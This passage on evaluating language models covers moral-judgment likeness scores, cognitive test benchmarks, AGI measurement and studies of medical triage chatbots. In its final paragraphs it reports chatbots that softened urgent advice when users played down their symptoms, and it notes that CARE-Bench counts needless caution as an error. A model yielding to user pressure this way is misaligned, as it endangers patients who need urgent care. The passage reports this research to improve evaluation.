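This proposal would reward a model for agreeing with most people even when they are wrong. In many countries, most people once thought it right to deny women the vote, and a model that matched their answers perfectly would have repeated their mistake. The same model could also score differently if a researcher recruited participants in another country.

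A defender of likeness scores can reply that human data describe people's moral judgments and need not serve as a norm. If a model correctly predicts that 70% of people would condemn a certain lie, it can warn a user that the lie will cause offence, whether or not the lie is wrong. This reply is good enough for psychologists who study moral judgment and for anyone testing whether a model can forecast people's reactions. It fails if a developer picks the model with the highest likeness score to give moral advice, because the developer is then treating likeness as the norm. An answer key has the same problem because it also records somebody's moral judgment.

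An experiment can reveal some faults without comparing the model's answers to correct ones or to people's. If a model condemns a lie told by Peter and excuses the same lie told by Paul, it is inconsistent, because the name has no bearing on whether the lie was wrong. As in the disease problem, the evaluator doesn't have to decide which answer is right.

### Psychological tests scored with a key

A test doesn't become an experiment because psychologists invented it. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, turned three psychological tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition. One consists of pattern puzzles and another is a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes. In the third, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The score is

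score = (tokens found / tokens hidden) × (1 − needless guesses / valid guesses)

A model that finds six of eight tokens, with half its guesses unnecessary, scores 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. A model that finds all eight, with five-eighths of its guesses unnecessary, gets the same score. Although the test comes from psychology, this score, like accuracy, doesn't show the pattern of a model's errors.

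NeuroCognition's comparisons between conditions are more informative than its overall scores because they can suggest why people and models fail. Eleven people averaged 0.90 on the box task when they had to remember their earlier guesses and 0.98 when they could see them. The models always had a record of their earlier guesses, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. In one comparison, adding text that repeated what the picture showed raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to work with information they already have. However, the human sample was small, and trouble reading the pictures could also explain GPT-5's improvement.

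*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's much broader plan for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The plan divides these abilities into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. For each faculty, an evaluator would report the percentage of people that a model outperforms. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, doing the same tasks under the same conditions as the model. Good tests for several faculties don't exist yet, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a hackathon to build them.

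This framework uses human data to decide whether a model is human-level, not whether it is human-like. A model that outperforms 99% of people on a memory test probably doesn't forget the things people forget. Burnell and colleagues say they measure what a system can accomplish, not how, and they leave its tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, to other tests. Ranking a model against people also requires a scale on which higher is better, so it doesn't suit judgments such as blame ratings, where 70 is not better than 50.

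*CogBattery* (2026) is closer to an experiment because it compares models with published human results for each condition of a task. It reports that a model can show an effect in the same direction as people but make different errors. For example, a model may be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, as people are, but its confidence may still be a poorer guide than theirs to which answers are right.

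### Benchmarks, games and cognitive tests

Momentè and colleagues compared three kinds of test, including benchmarks (MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard) and games, on eight models with downloadable weights. In one game, Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain other words and a partner tries to guess it. Llama 3.3 70B and the similarly large Qwen2.5 72B had nearly the same benchmark scores but performed very differently in several of the games. Games therefore add information about how well a model uses language with a partner.

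A lost game doesn't show which ability the model lacked, so the researchers added cognitive tests that each target one ability. Models that did well on tests of logical and causal reasoning tended to do well on both benchmarks and games. Scores on tests of working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with performance on games.

The researchers call this analysis speculative, and eight models are too few for firm conclusions. One correlation can be statistically significant and another fall just short even when the two don't reliably differ. Many of the cognitive tests are also datasets with answer keys. The test for social common sense is Social IQA, and people in Ying and colleagues' study often disagreed with its key. The comparison provides better evidence that games add something to benchmarks than it does about which abilities explain the difference.

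### A medical-advice assistant

Suppose a health service wants a chatbot that tells people whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. A benchmark can test whether the model knows enough medicine, whether it judges the urgency of a written case correctly, and whether a new version does worse than the last. Doctors can write the answer key, and nobody wants the model to copy patients' mistakes. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of advice, points out that the key should treat too much caution as an error as well as too little, since sending people to urgent care needlessly adds to demand.

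A benchmark can't show whether people make better decisions with a chatbot's help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants read medical scenarios, named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action.

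| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without a model, then scored their answers against a key written by doctors. People without a model were significantly better at naming conditions and about as good at choosing an action. An experiment can therefore use an answer key too, but the researchers needed the random assignment and the comparison group to show that the models hadn't helped.

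In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. Benchmark scores did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions when their users scored below 20% in the experiment. Simulated patients didn't predict the failures either, because they did better than real people, and how well they named conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so a health service would have to repeat the experiment with its own chatbot.

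Experiments on the model alone can show what changes its advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. In 52% of emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough. *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, an epocrates summary for clinicians, reports that playing down the symptoms made the odds of a shift towards less urgent care 11.7 times as high. That would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect.

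The answer format may have contributed to the 52%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that making models answer with A, B, C or D caused failures in some cases, and that a more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Taken together with a second, closer replication, this result did not support the simple claim that natural conversation solves the problem. A health service should therefore vary the format before it relies on any one score.

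Once an experiment has found a weakness, developers can turn it into a benchmark. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes triage chatbots that recognised emergencies at first but softened their advice when a simulated user played down the symptoms. Users' ratings would probably not have exposed this, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. In tests for a deployment in Kenya, the chatbot initially kept its urgent advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After developers changed the instructions and the surrounding software, versions built on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, a medical model, kept the advice in every scenario where the simulated user played down symptoms. Developers can rerun those scenarios on every new version, but only a study with real patients can show whether patients follow the advice.
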